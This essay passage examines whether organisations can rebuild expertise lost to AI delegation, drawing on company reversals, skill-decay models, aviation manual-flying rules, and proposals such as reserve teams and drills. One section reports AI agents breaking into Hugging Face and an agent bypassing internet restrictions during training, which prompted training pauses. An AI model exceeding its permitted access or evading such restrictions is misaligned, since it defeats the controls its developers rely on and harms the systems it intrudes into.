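Companies have started to take back some of the work they gave to AI. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in early 2024 that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost, that this had hurt quality, and that it was hiring people again so that customers could always reach a human. Klarna kept the assistant, which still handled most of the chats.

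Commonwealth Bank of Australia said in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new AI voice system had reduced the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs had not been redundant, and let the staff choose between keeping their roles, moving to other jobs in the bank and leaving.

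Both reversals were possible because skilled people were easy to find. Commonwealth Bank's employees had barely had time to leave. Klarna had never stopped using human agents, and many people have done customer service work or can learn it in weeks. Both companies also saw the problem almost at once, because customers complain about bad service and wait in longer queues.

These cases are evidence against the claim that work delegated to AI can never be taken back. They offer little evidence about whether expertise that takes years to acquire can be rebuilt, because neither company had lost any of it. A much better test would have been a bank whose call centre staff had been away for ten years, with nobody left who remembered how to run the call centre.

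Sudden losses of access to AI are a different kind of test because users can't prepare for them. When ChatGPT was down for much of a day in June 2025, people could wait or switch to another chatbot. An outage that short shows how many people routinely use the tool, but not whether they could learn to work without it.

A longer interruption occurred in Italy in the spring of 2023, when OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks after the country's data protection authority intervened. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared software developers in Italy with those in other European countries. They first estimated that Italian developers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more people looked for ways around the block. A later analysis with more developers found that less experienced developers briefly produced more and better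 code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones got slower at routine tasks.

When the ban began, ChatGPT had been public for only four months, so the developers had had little time to lose any skill. The ban therefore showed how quickly people adjust to losing a convenient tool, which seems to take days or weeks, partly because they find another way to get it. Repeating the experiment on developers who have used AI for three years would require another ban.

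### What remains after the system has gone

"Capability debris", or lost skill that outlasts an AI system, is part of a broader argument in Victor Frimpong's *AI Debris*. Frimpong thinks AI governance concentrates on systems while they are running and treats switching one off as a technical step. He describes several other kinds of debris, two of which would make it harder to rebuild skills.

One is what he calls procedural debris, where the organisation's workflow still follows the system's categories and checklists after the system has gone. The ministry's templates, for example, might still ask for a probability and three supporting indicators, because the advisor wrote that way, and leave no room for an analyst to say that the question was the wrong one. The other is data debris, the system's outputs in the organisation's own records. A recruit who learned to write assessments from the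 last five years of the ministry's archive would mostly be learning from the advisor.

If the ministry had withdrawn the advisor because it suspected a slant, people who trained on the archive would learn the slant too. To prevent this, the ministry would need to record, as each assessment was written, whether a person or the advisor had drafted it, because the two may be hard to tell apart later.

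The evidence for capability debris is thin. Frimpong's two main examples are a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned after it learned to penalise women, and a Dutch tax office algorithm that contributed to false fraud accusations against about 26,000 families. The Dutch case shows that harm to people and to trust in government can continue for years after a system stops. Neither case shows that staff had lost skills, and Frimpong acknowledges that nobody has published an independent account of how Amazon's recruiters judged applicants afterwards. He relies on Bainbridge and the study of the Finnish accountants for the claim that skills are lost.

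### What a recovery needs

The recoveries described so far depended on people who could still teach the work, usable records, a source of skill outside the organisation, enough time, and some way to tell whether the new attempt was any good.

| | People who still had the skill | Records | Outside source of skill | How the organisation could tell it had succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fogbank | Too few for the agency to make it | Lost or incomplete | No open market for a secret material | Tests of the finished material |
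| Celestial navigation | Officers trained before the cuts | Textbooks and a yearly almanac | Merchant marine training | Comparison with GPS |
| Klarna | Its remaining human agents | Of little importance | A large labour market | Customers' reactions |
| Commonwealth Bank | The same 45 employees | Of little importance | Not needed | Call volumes and queues |

An institution does not need all of these at once. Commonwealth Bank did not need records because it still had the people, and an institution with no teachers of its own can hire them, as the successor to the Office of Technology Assessment did. The Fogbank engineers had the least to work with, but they succeeded through trial and error because they could test what they made. Trial and error works badly without such a test, and the ministry would seldom have one for its assessments.

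Teachers are the hardest thing to replace for work like this, because the ministry's files contain finished assessments but not the arguments behind them. Former analysts now working at a university or in an allied country's foreign ministry could teach recruits to weigh evidence and judge a source, but not how far to trust each of the ministry's own embassies. The ministry might also not want to share its secrets with them. It would have to rebuild some of its expertise in-house.

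How much time an institution has to rebuild expertise depends on what keeps the work going in the meantime. Older warheads stayed in service while engineers struggled with Fogbank, although the delay caused the Navy logistical problems. The ministry could keep its advisor running while it trained new analysts, as the Navy kept GPS. That would work if the ministry had only decided that it was too dependent on the advisor. If it thought the advisor was misleading it, keeping the advisor would be dangerous, and the ministry would have to choose between suspect assessments and very few assessments.

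The number of teachers also limits how fast an office can grow. Suppose it takes three years to train an analyst, and each experienced analyst can train two recruits at a time while doing some of her own work. If everyone stays, an office with two experienced analysts will have six after three years and eighteen after six. An office with one will have three after three years and nine after six, and will need nine years to get back to twenty. An office with none cannot start until someone comes from outside to teach.

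## When does the loss become hard to reverse?

An office may be unable to recover a lost skill because its people relearn it too slowly or its managers never see a good moment to start. The causal-loop diagram of the Finnish accounting firm showed how skill declines but included no numbers. Two mathematical models from 2026 include numbers, but they give different results on whether a lost skill comes back.

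### A model in which skill collapses

Three engineers at Kyungpook National University in South Korea built the model in *The enrichment paradox* from two equations. The first describes how people's capability changes over time, and the second how much of their work they delegate:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD(1 − D)D̄

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| H | What people can do without AI, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (full capability) |
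| D | The share of their tasks that they delegate, from 0 to 1 |
| D̄ | The average of D across the population |
| K | What the AI can do, on the same scale as H |
| dH/dt, dD/dt | The speeds at which H and D change |
| α | How fast practice builds capability |
| β | How fast disuse erodes it |
| ε | A small allowance (0.01) for learning from scratch |
| γ | How strongly people respond to the gap between K and H |
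| δ | The strength of social pressure to delegate |

The first half of the top equation represents learning. People learn only from the tasks they still do themselves, and they learn less as they approach full capability. The engineers also assume that people need some skill to gain more, as a student needs algebra to learn calculus, so learning almost stops when H is close to zero. The second half represents forgetting, which is fastest for skilled people who delegate nearly everything.

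In the bottom equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and less when it is worse. Social pressure can only increase delegation. If γ and δ are equal and everyone delegates 80% of their work, people start to delegate less only once their capability exceeds the AI's by 0.8, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

When K is below 1, the equations have two stable end states. In one, people have full capability and delegate nothing, and in the other, they delegate everything and have no capability. Which one they reach depends on where they start.

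The engineers then simulated 100 people over 200 time steps, with some random variation and an AI that failed 5% of the time. When K was below 0.80, people's average capability ended above 0.80. It ended at 0.59 when K was 0.85, 0.16 when K was 0.90 and 0.05 when K was 0.95. The engineers call the point of steepest decline, around K = 0.85, the critical threshold.

In the equations alone, full capability stays stable until K reaches 1. The threshold is lower in the simulation, at 0.85, because random variation pushes some people past the tipping point earlier. The starting point probably matters too. The simulated people begin with a capability of about 0.8, so an AI at 0.85 is slightly better than they are. A population that started at 0.95 would presumably tip at a higher K.

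The engineers also tested a rule that people must do 20% of their tasks without AI. With K at 0.90, the rule raised final capability from 0.159 to 0.305. They describe this as preserving 92% more capability, but people under the rule still lost most of the 0.8 they began with.

### How good are the calibrations?

The engineers estimated the forgetting rate β in four fields. For each field, they had one figure for how much performance had fallen over a known period, and they chose the β that reproduced it. Any model with an adjustable forgetting rate can match a single figure exactly, so these fits cannot test the model, as the engineers acknowledge.

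Some of the figures are also doubtful. The colonoscopy figure counts the whole fall in the Polish study as lost capability, although a change in the patients probably explains part of it. The aviation figure treats 38% of pilots failing a task as a 38% decline in capability over about 20 years, although nobody had tested those pilots 20 years earlier.

Their largest test used mathematics scores from PISA, the international tests of 15-year-olds, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. They used each country's internet adoption as its level of delegation. With three adjustable parameters, the model accounted for 94.6% of the variation in 102 results. But some countries score higher than others for decades, so a model can account for much of the variation without explaining why scores change. Because delegation came from the internet figures, the test also covers only the first equation and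 provides no evidence for a threshold or for two end states. The engineers call the threshold a hypothesis and say that the PISA data cannot establish cause.

None of this evidence measures how people recover. The learning rate α, which determines the speed of recovery, is 1.0 in the four-field fits, 0.013 in the PISA fit and 0.05 in the calculation of recovery time. By that calculation, people would need about 2,000 time units to get from zero to half capability, but elsewhere the paper gives a recovery time of 78 units for the same value of ε. Solving the first equation with α at 0.05 and no delegation gives about 92.

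A time unit in the simulation has no fixed length, so 92 of them could be two years or a century. The engineers therefore have little support for their claim that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries to recover. For the same reason, nobody can check the threshold against the world today. On the engineers' measure, which compares AI and expert scores on professional exams and similar tests, GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023. They warn that such tests may overstate what AI can do in real work.

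### A manager who sees the loss coming

The second model is about a manager who knows that AI will erode a worker's skill and adopts it anyway. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, describe the worker's output and skill as follows:

output = (1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

dS/dt = κ(1 − u)(S̄ − S) − κuS

u is how heavily the worker uses AI, from 0 to 1, and S is the worker's skill, which equals their output without AI. S̄ is the highest skill they could reach, and κ is the speed of both learning and forgetting. The other Greek letters mean something different from before. α is what AI adds regardless of the user's skill, and β is how much more it adds for each unit of that skill. Each further use of AI adds less, because people hand over the easiest tasks first, and γ sets how much less. The manager chooses u to get the most output over time, counting each year for less than the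 one before at a discount rate δ.

Suppose the AI helps novices and veterans equally (β = 1), and take values that Caosun and Aral use for illustration: κ = 0.3, δ = 0.1, γ = 1 and S̄ = 1. If α is also 1, the manager's best choice is to give the AI about an eighth of the work (u = 0.125). Output immediately rises by 11%. Skill then falls gradually from 1 to 0.875. After about seven years, output drops below its level before the AI arrived, and output eventually settles 1.6% below that level.

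The manager foresaw this and was right, by their own standard, to adopt the AI, because the early gains matter more to them than the small permanent loss. For seven years, anyone judging by output would call the purchase a success.

With these numbers, the same thing happens whenever α is between 0.75 and 1.25. Below 0.75 the manager does not adopt the AI. Above 1.25 the AI is good enough that output stays higher for good, even though skill still falls. The lost skill remains a problem for a ministry that might need to withdraw the AI.

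Caosun and Aral use the word "trap" only for cases in which the worker ends up worse off over a lifetime than if AI had never arrived. In their model, this cannot happen to workers who choose how much AI to use and care only about their output, but it can happen when a manager chooses for them. In one example, a manager who expects to stay three years sets AI use at 0.26, while a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 0.14. The worker's skill settles at 0.75 under the manager's choice, compared with 0.86 under the worker's own. A foreign minister who expects to leave after three years is in much the same position as that manager, since the ministry's analysts may stay for thirty.

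In the model, a workforce can also split into two groups. If the AI helps weaker workers much more than strong ones, the weaker ones rely on it, lose skill and then rely on it more, while the strong ones keep practising. In Caosun and Aral's example, workers who start below a third of their potential lose all their skill, and everyone else reaches full potential.

Caosun and Aral chose the model's numbers for illustration and did not calibrate them, so the model can't show how common the trap is. It does show that managers can knowingly let skill decline without making any mistake by their own standards, so telling them about the loss may not be enough to make them stop it.

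### Why the models disagree about recovery

In Caosun and Aral's model, a worker who stops using AI always recovers, and when κ is 0.3, the gap between current skill and full potential halves every 2.3 years. Beginners progress fastest because they have the most left to learn. In *The enrichment paradox*, beginners make almost no progress because learning depends on the skill they already have. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about how existing skill affects learning, and neither team had data on recovery to support its choice.

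Beginners learn quickly when they have a good teacher, so Caosun and Aral's assumption is the better one for an individual. The other assumption has some merit for an organisation. A ministry's recruits learn from its own analysts, so the office's average skill also indicates how much teaching it can offer. Caosun and Aral acknowledge that their model leaves out the loss of teachers.

### The ministry in numbers

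A simpler version of the first equation can show what this might mean for the foreign ministry. Suppose the average skill of its analysts, H, changes each year by

0.3(1 − D)H(1 − H) − 0.2DH

where D is the share of the work they delegate. The numbers 0.3 and 0.2 are invented for the example, and nobody has measured them for any real office.

The ministry's analysts start with skill H = 0.90, and the ministry delegates 80% of its work to the advisor. In the first year the analysts gain 0.005 from the little practice they get and lose 0.144 through disuse, so H falls to 0.76. After five years it is 0.42. The ministry then withdraws the advisor and does all the work itself.

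| Years in each phase | Skill while delegating 80% | Skill after taking all the work back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| 6 | | 0.83 |
| 7 | | 0.87 |
| 8 | | 0.90 |

The decline takes five years and recovery takes eight. If the ministry had waited ten years before withdrawing the advisor, skill would have fallen to 0.22 and recovery would have taken twelve years. Recovery is slow and expensive, but the office always returns to its earlier level of skill. These recovery times may even be too pessimistic for veterans, who usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it.

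The share of work the ministry delegates matters as much as how long it delegates it. If it delegated 40% of its work indefinitely, skill would settle at about 0.56. At 60% or more, skill would keep falling towards zero.

The calculation assumes that someone is there to correct people's drafts while they relearn. If the last capable analysts have left, people have to teach themselves, and they learn much less from practice. Lowering the learning rate from 0.3 to 0.05 to reflect this stretches the recovery from eight years to about fifty. If the rate falls to zero, skill stays at 0.42 however much the analysts practise, and the loss can't be reversed until the ministry finds teachers elsewhere.

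An average score also doesn't show how skill is distributed. A score of 0.42 could describe an office of twenty mediocre analysts, or one with eight excellent analysts and twelve who can't do the work. The second office has plenty of people who can teach, but if all eight are close to retirement, it could lose nearly all its expertise within a few years.

### Waiting until people beat the AI

A cautious manager might promise to return the work to people as soon as they do it better than the advisor, but in the example, this rule means they never get it back.

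Suppose the advisor scores 0.75 on the same scale. The ministry's analysts scored 0.90 when it arrived, but the ministry bought it for speed. After one year of delegating 80% of the work, the analysts score 0.76, still just ahead. Under the rule, the manager would have returned the work to them at any point in that year. After two years they score 0.65. From then on the manager would keep the advisor under the same rule, so the analysts get little practice and fall further behind.

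Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, analysed this kind of feedback mathematically. When people delegate a fixed share of their work, their skill settles at the same level wherever they start. When they delegate more because the AI is doing better than they are, they can end up either skilled and delegating nothing, or unskilled and delegating everything. A small difference in their initial skill or habits can decide which.

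In Huang and Vishnoi's model, better AI makes the bad outcome more likely because more people start out behind it. Overestimating the AI has the same effect, because people respond to how good they think it is. Huang and Vishnoi did not fit the model to data, and they assumed that people who keep practising eventually overtake the AI. If the AI were better than any person, the good outcome would disappear.

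Even if the ministry ignores the rule and withdraws the advisor after five years, improvements in AI affect how long its analysts remain behind the advisors that rivals still use. The table assumes that the rivals' advisors also scored 0.75 when the ministry bought its own.

| Rivals' advisors | When the ministry's analysts overtake them |
|---|---|
| Stay at 0.75 | In the fifth year after withdrawal |
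| Improve by 0.01 a year | In the eighth year |
| Improve by 0.02 a year | Never |

The rule compares the advisor with analysts whose skills the advisor has weakened. It would be fairer to compare it with the 0.90 they could reach again, taking into account the losses during the years they would need to recover. If an advisor scored 0.95, it would outperform even the original analysts, and the ministry would need a different reason to withdraw it. That reason might be a slant in its assessments. A slant that affects two assessments a year would hardly change the score, because scores come mostly from ordinary cases.

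### Rivals who keep their advisors

For the first four years after withdrawal, the ministry's analysts would be worse and much slower than the advisors its rivals use. If a border crisis came in the second year, they would be at 0.57. The minister who made the decision would be blamed for it, and the benefit would come under a successor.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that companies which insist on close human oversight will lose to companies that hand more decisions to AI, and that states will face the same pressure from other states. They write that those who resist "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". They think this pressure could leave humanity as a whole with little influence over its own future, even if no AI system seeks power, and that the loss could become "effectively irreversible".

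One of their mechanisms, anticipatory disinvestment, starts before AI can do the work. People who expect AI to take over a skill have less reason to learn it, and employers have less reason to teach it. This would make the ministry's recovery harder by shrinking the pool of outside teachers and recruits that most successful recoveries so far have depended on.

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues from incentives but does not measure how strong they are. The pressure also differs between companies and governments. A company that falls behind can go bankrupt within a year or two, but a foreign ministry with slow assessments continues to exist. It may negotiate worse, and that may harm its country, but governments tolerate bad ministries for a long time.

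The pressure is already visible in military planning, where speed is valuable. CSIS (2025), a Washington think tank, proposed replacing American military staffs with smaller ones that use AI to "out-cycle" China. An army that did this would have fewer planners to fall back on if it later stopped trusting the AI. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the United States already uses AI in targeting to get information to commanders faster in its war against Iran.

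How much skill is at risk depends on which tasks staff hand to AI. In an account published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, a plans officer spent twenty minutes talking through a complicated defence while colleagues added details. Thirty minutes later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a draft brigade order. The officers still devised the plan, so the tool mostly saved them writing. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that proposes courses of action itself. Planners who relied on such a system would get less practice at devising plans, the central part of their job.

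Intelligence agencies are moving in the same direction. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, expects AI to become an everyday "co-worker" for analysts, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it*, which adds that rigorous analysis is harder to speed up than collecting and sorting data. Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, published in the CIA's journal, describes the analyst's main work as sensemaking, which includes forming hypotheses, judging between rival interpretations and bringing out dissent. In Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026), the computer scientist Morteza Dehghani warns that language models' step-by-step reasoning can discourage experienced analysts from following the hunches that help them spot rare exceptions. An agency with a faster rival would be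 tempted to delegate this judgment to AI, even though mistakes in it are the hardest to see.

### Rivals make bad decisions too

Competition stops an organization from taking work back from AI only if its rivals gain from delegating. A rival doesn't gain from an AI advisor that misreads an unprecedented crisis, even if the advisor is fast. In experiments at the US Army War College, reported in Military Strategy Magazine, language models could not calculate reliably, reason properly about geography or remember reliably over long periods. Newer models may do better, but an army that had replaced its planners with the models tested would have been worse off than a slower army that kept its planners.

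Rivals also lose skill. In the example based on Caosun and Aral's model, the office that adopts AI leads for seven years, then falls slightly behind a competitor that held out. But if the AI improved enough to raise α from 1 to more than 1.25 within those seven years, the adopter would stay ahead.

A ministry can also reduce the harm from falling behind. It can borrow assessments from an ally while it retrains its own people, or take back work on only the few subjects where a misleading advisor could do the most harm. Rivals could in principle agree to limit their use of AI advisors, but a government can easily hide how much its analysts use them.

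### The companies that paused

AI companies face stronger competition than any ministry, and their promises have changed under it. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing more capable models, and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's willingness to stop thus came to depend partly on how close its rivals were, as the ministry's would.

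Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some work later that year. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026), OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

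In September an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The company then said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards in place.

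These pauses are evidence against the idea that competition makes stopping impossible, and they fit poorly with accounts in which AI progress never stops. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, and identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption these scenarios share.

But stopping for a few weeks is much easier than accepting eight years of weaker analysis. The companies paused AI development and testing, but did not hand their research back to people working unaided. OpenAI's September pause came closest to doing so, because it covered the use of its best models with tools, but its staff could presumably still use older ones. The companies also had a clear reason to act, such as a break-in, whereas a minister with a subtly slanted advisor would not.

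AI companies seem to find it hard to slow down alone. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate the pace of development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", according to the news agency ANI. Anthropic did commit on its own to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised to match it. A company that slows down loses its lead if others carry on, while admitting evaluators sets it back much less.

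## Which skills are worth keeping, and what keeps them alive?

An institution can try to keep a skill through practice so that it doesn't have to spend years rebuilding it. But practice takes time, and no office can keep every skill it has ever had. Before the foreign ministry pays to keep its analysts in practice, it needs an answer to people who think most skills lost to machines are not worth saving.

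### The case for letting skills go

Clerks used to add long columns of figures in their heads. After calculators took over, the clerks got worse at arithmetic, and hardly anyone would now pay to bring the skill back. Practising it takes time that could be spent learning something a machine can't do, so a skill can be useful and still not be worth maintaining.

People are also often more capable with AI than alone, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which found only thin field evidence that they become less capable on their own. That evidence consists of the contested Polish colonoscopy study, the research on pilots and some small or correlational findings, while a large body of research on earlier technologies points the other way. Even Tapani Rinta-Kahila, who studied the Finnish accountants, says in Digital Nation's *AI and skillsets* that "the train has gone" and that the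 question is which skills to retain.

Staff who lose technical skills may gain other abilities. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) suggests that this loss can become "re-skilling" in judgement if people reflect on how their capacities are changing. For example, an analyst who no longer spends her mornings summarising newspapers could use the time to talk to diplomats.

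The ministry might not need people as a fallback. If its advisor failed, it could buy another from a different company by the end of the week, and the replacement might be better than the original analysts were. Keeping twenty people in practice would then be an expensive way to prepare for a problem that a new contract could solve.

I find this persuasive for arithmetic.

 

The long record of harmless skill losses is good evidence about tools like calculators but weaker evidence about AI advisors. A calculator is almost never wrong and has no stake in the answer, anyone can check it against another calculator, and an adult can relearn column addition in days. An AI advisor differs on each of these points. For example, a second advisor that learned from similar material may share the first one's mistakes, and if the two disagree about whether a neighbouring country will back down, someone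 in the ministry has to decide which is right.

### A test for skills worth keeping

A skill is worth paying to keep if the institution is responsible for the result, failure would do serious damage, there is no independent check on the work, and the skill would be slow to rebuild.

| Skill | Who answers for the result | Cost of failure | Independent check | Time to rebuild | Worth keeping? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
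| Adding columns of figures | The office | Usually small | Another calculator | Days | No |
| Summarising foreign newspapers | The ministry | Usually small | The original article | Weeks | Not for its own sake |
| Fixed-asset accounting | The accountant, by law | Sanctions and lost clients | The tax office, but late | About two years at the Finnish firm | Yes, in several people |
| Flying an airliner by hand | The crew | Lives | Other instruments, but with little time to act | Too long to start in an emergency | Yes |
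| Judging what a neighbour will do in a crisis | The ministry | Possibly a war | None in time | Years | Yes |

A check is useful only if it leaves time to correct the problem. A pilot, for example, knows at once when the autopilot disconnects, but she still has to fly the plane by hand.

A manager can go wrong by applying the test to one task at a time. Summarising newspapers isn't worth preserving for its own sake, but recruits may learn from it which papers repeat the government's line, and they need that knowledge to judge a crisis. So a chore that fails the test may still be worth giving to recruits because it teaches a skill that passes.

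Small losses also add up. Šucha compares AI to pollution, which regulators learned to judge by its total load rather than source by source. The ministry could approve thirty individually harmless AI tools, one for each chore, and leave staff with no skill to practise for a whole day. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition* adds that staff might always hand over the same narrow skill first. It finds no sure way to prevent this, partly because the system that frees the most time for judgement often deserves priority.

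### What airlines require

Aviation has the most developed rules for preserving skills in work that machines normally do. *Pilots*, a section of the online code of US federal regulations (eCFR), requires airline pilots to practise several manoeuvres by hand in an advanced simulator every 24 months, including slow flight, flying without reliable airspeed, instrument departures and arrivals, and recovering when the plane has pitched or rolled too far. Pilots must also recover from a full stall with an instructor guiding them, and practise recovering from a bounced landing every 36 months.

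The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted this rule in 2013 but gave airlines until 2019 to comply. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the rule added at least two hours to initial classroom training and 30 minutes to the recurrent course, on top of the simulator sessions.

For ordinary flights, the FAA only gives advice. Its *Flightpath Management* (2022) encourages airlines to let pilots fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, and potentially entire flights. The captain should decide each time whether to fly by hand, taking account of the weather, the traffic and the crew's experience. The FAA advises against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

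European regulators are more cautious. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), also encourages manual flying, but advises airlines to assess carefully when pilots can practise with passengers on board. It also advises them to use flight data to check whether hand-flown planes stray further from their intended path. The bulletin is not binding, and European airlines' policies range from full automation except at take-off and landing to encouraging pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude.

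Regulators have been slow to check whether their advice works. In 2013 the FAA urged airlines to give pilots more manual flying, but three years later it had not determined whether they were doing so, according to *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), a report by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general. The FAA estimated that automation was in use for 90% of flight time. The inspector general visited nine airlines, and PBS reported that two of them actively discouraged manual flying in normal conditions.

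That audit predates the simulator rule's deadline, so it can't show whether the compulsory training works. According to Massy-Beresford and Broderick's *ICAO Study*, a working group sponsored by the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, found that many pilots still rely too much on automation and lack basic hand-flying skills. Aviation therefore shows one way to make practice compulsory, but it offers little proof of how much practice is enough.

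### Regular work with the AI switched off

An office can copy the airlines by setting aside some work for people to do without AI. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) lists several ways to do this. Institutions can create settings where nobody uses AI, require a minimum number of unaided cases before giving someone access to it, or grant access in stages. The last two mainly protect newcomers, who would otherwise never learn the task.

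The best evidence that unaided work preserves skill comes from the Japanese colonoscopy centre, where doctors who did about half their examinations without AI showed no decline over three years. Nobody knows whether a tenth or a fifth would have been enough.

*The enrichment paradox* also simulates engineers trying shares other than the one-fifth described earlier, again with an AI that scored 0.90.

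| Share of tasks without AI | Final capability |
|---|---|
| No rule | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

In the simulation, even people who do two-fifths of their tasks unaided end up a third below their starting capability of about 0.8. The engineers who built the model describe the FAA's advice on manual flying as, in effect, a mandatory practice policy, and think other fields could extend it. But the FAA recommends practice without specifying how much flying should be manual, and warns against quotas that lack evidence. The simulation doesn't provide that evidence, because its learning and forgetting rates are invented.

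Setting aside a fixed share of tasks also ignores the differences between them. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, the February 2026 paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, proposes a delegation system that chooses which tasks people do. It would occasionally give them tasks it would otherwise give to an AI, purely to maintain their skills. The researchers accept that this introduces "minor inefficiencies". For junior staff, the system would track each person's progress, pick tasks slightly beyond their current ability, and withdraw its help as they improve.

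This could teach a recruit more than a random fifth of the work would, though the researchers did not test the proposal. If the ministry distrusts its AI advisor, the head of the office would do better to choose the tasks herself, because an AI that chose them could keep people from practising the subjects on which it was misleading them.

### Does occasional practice preserve judgement?

Routine skills seem easier to keep up than judgement. Among the pilots in the simulator study, hand skills had lasted better than navigation, and rehearsing instrument failures had not helped. The FAA similarly reports that, in accidents and incidents, manual flying errors during abnormal events tend to come from weak cognitive skills. It also notes that the standard hand-flown exercises may not measure pilots' real skill because pilots know them so well. It recommends unexpected exercises, such as flying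 a visual approach from 20 miles out without the usual steering aids or guidance from air traffic control.

*Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) describes research finding that cognitive skills often need more attention and mental rehearsal than procedural ones. It also warns that working through AI can give people a false impression of having practised. The ministry's analysts may feel experienced after editing 200 drafts on border disputes, even if none of them has had to form a view of a dispute.

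An unaided day spent on routine briefings would therefore probably preserve the ability to write routine briefings. To preserve judgement, analysts would have to work on difficult cases, where the sources conflict, and find out afterwards how well they did. Hümmer and colleagues recommend alternating assisted and unassisted work for this reason, with progressively harder problems and feedback, but they did not test the recommendation.

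The ministry seldom learns whether an assessment was right, but it can still get useful feedback by having two analysts assess the same border dispute separately and then defend their conclusions to each other. This would also bring back the informal arguments through which the office used to pass on its tacit knowledge.

### Forming a judgement before seeing the AI's

A cheaper measure is to require people to record their own judgment before they consult the system. An analyst would write down what she expects the neighbour to do, how confident she is and what would change her mind before opening the advisor's draft. According to Singh and colleagues, the energy company Shell requires its early-career employees to frame a problem before they use AI. This is one of the few such rules at a named company.

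This gives an analyst practice at the central part of the job and leaves a record of her view that the advisor could not have influenced. If the office kept these notes, it could track how often people changed their minds after reading the draft, and in which direction. A consistent shift towards seeing the neighbour as hostile would be a reason to investigate.

Forming a judgment before seeing the AI's doesn't guarantee that people will stick to a correct answer. The pathology experts described earlier sometimes dropped a correct estimate of their own for a wrong one from the AI. An analyst who expects to read a better assessment from the AI in ten minutes may also write her own carelessly.

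*Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests asking experts for a detailed rationale, or for a pre-mortem, in which they imagine that a decision has failed and explain why. It recommends doing this only in uncertain or critical cases, because people who have to justify everything soon start approving requests without thinking.

Another approach is to show people how they use AI. In an experiment reported in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), participants received feedback on what their recent use of an AI assistant meant for their own practice, and they handed less of their thinking to the assistant. Such feedback costs almost nothing to provide. But people who are short of time may ignore it after a few weeks, and an employer would have to keep measuring to find out.

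### A small team that still does the whole task

The ministry could keep a few people fully in practice instead of keeping everyone partly in practice. Three of its twenty analysts might write every assessment on certain subjects without the advisor, and train one or two recruits as they work.

If, as assumed earlier, an experienced analyst can train two recruits every three years, a team of three could become nine after three years and 27 after six. A ministry that kept that team could get back to 20 analysts within six years of withdrawing the advisor, whereas a ministry with only one experienced analyst would need nine. The team would also produce assessments that the advisor had not influenced, which the ministry could use to test the advisor and teach recruits.

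No published study has compared offices with and without a reserve team. The Navy's return to celestial navigation and Klarna's return to human agents are indirect evidence for keeping one, since both organizations could still find people who knew the work.

A reserve team of three is safer than the Finnish firm's single key user, but its members may all retire at about the same time, and ambitious analysts may avoid the team as bad for their careers. To prevent this, the ministry would have to rotate people through the team and count time there towards promotion. The other seventeen analysts would still lose skill, so the team could teach others but not replace the whole office.

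### Drills and the dependency index

An institution can also switch the system off to find out what expertise it has lost. The ministry could withdraw the advisor for a week without warning and see which assessments arrived late, which were poor and which nobody knew how to start. If the Finnish firm had prepared one client's accounts by hand each year, somebody would probably have discovered the yearly entries that the program was making.

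A drill tests people more than it trains them, and people who know when a drill is coming learn to prepare for it, as Air France's crews did with inspectors. A surprise drill is riskier because a real crisis could begin the same week, so the head of the office would need the authority to end the drill immediately.

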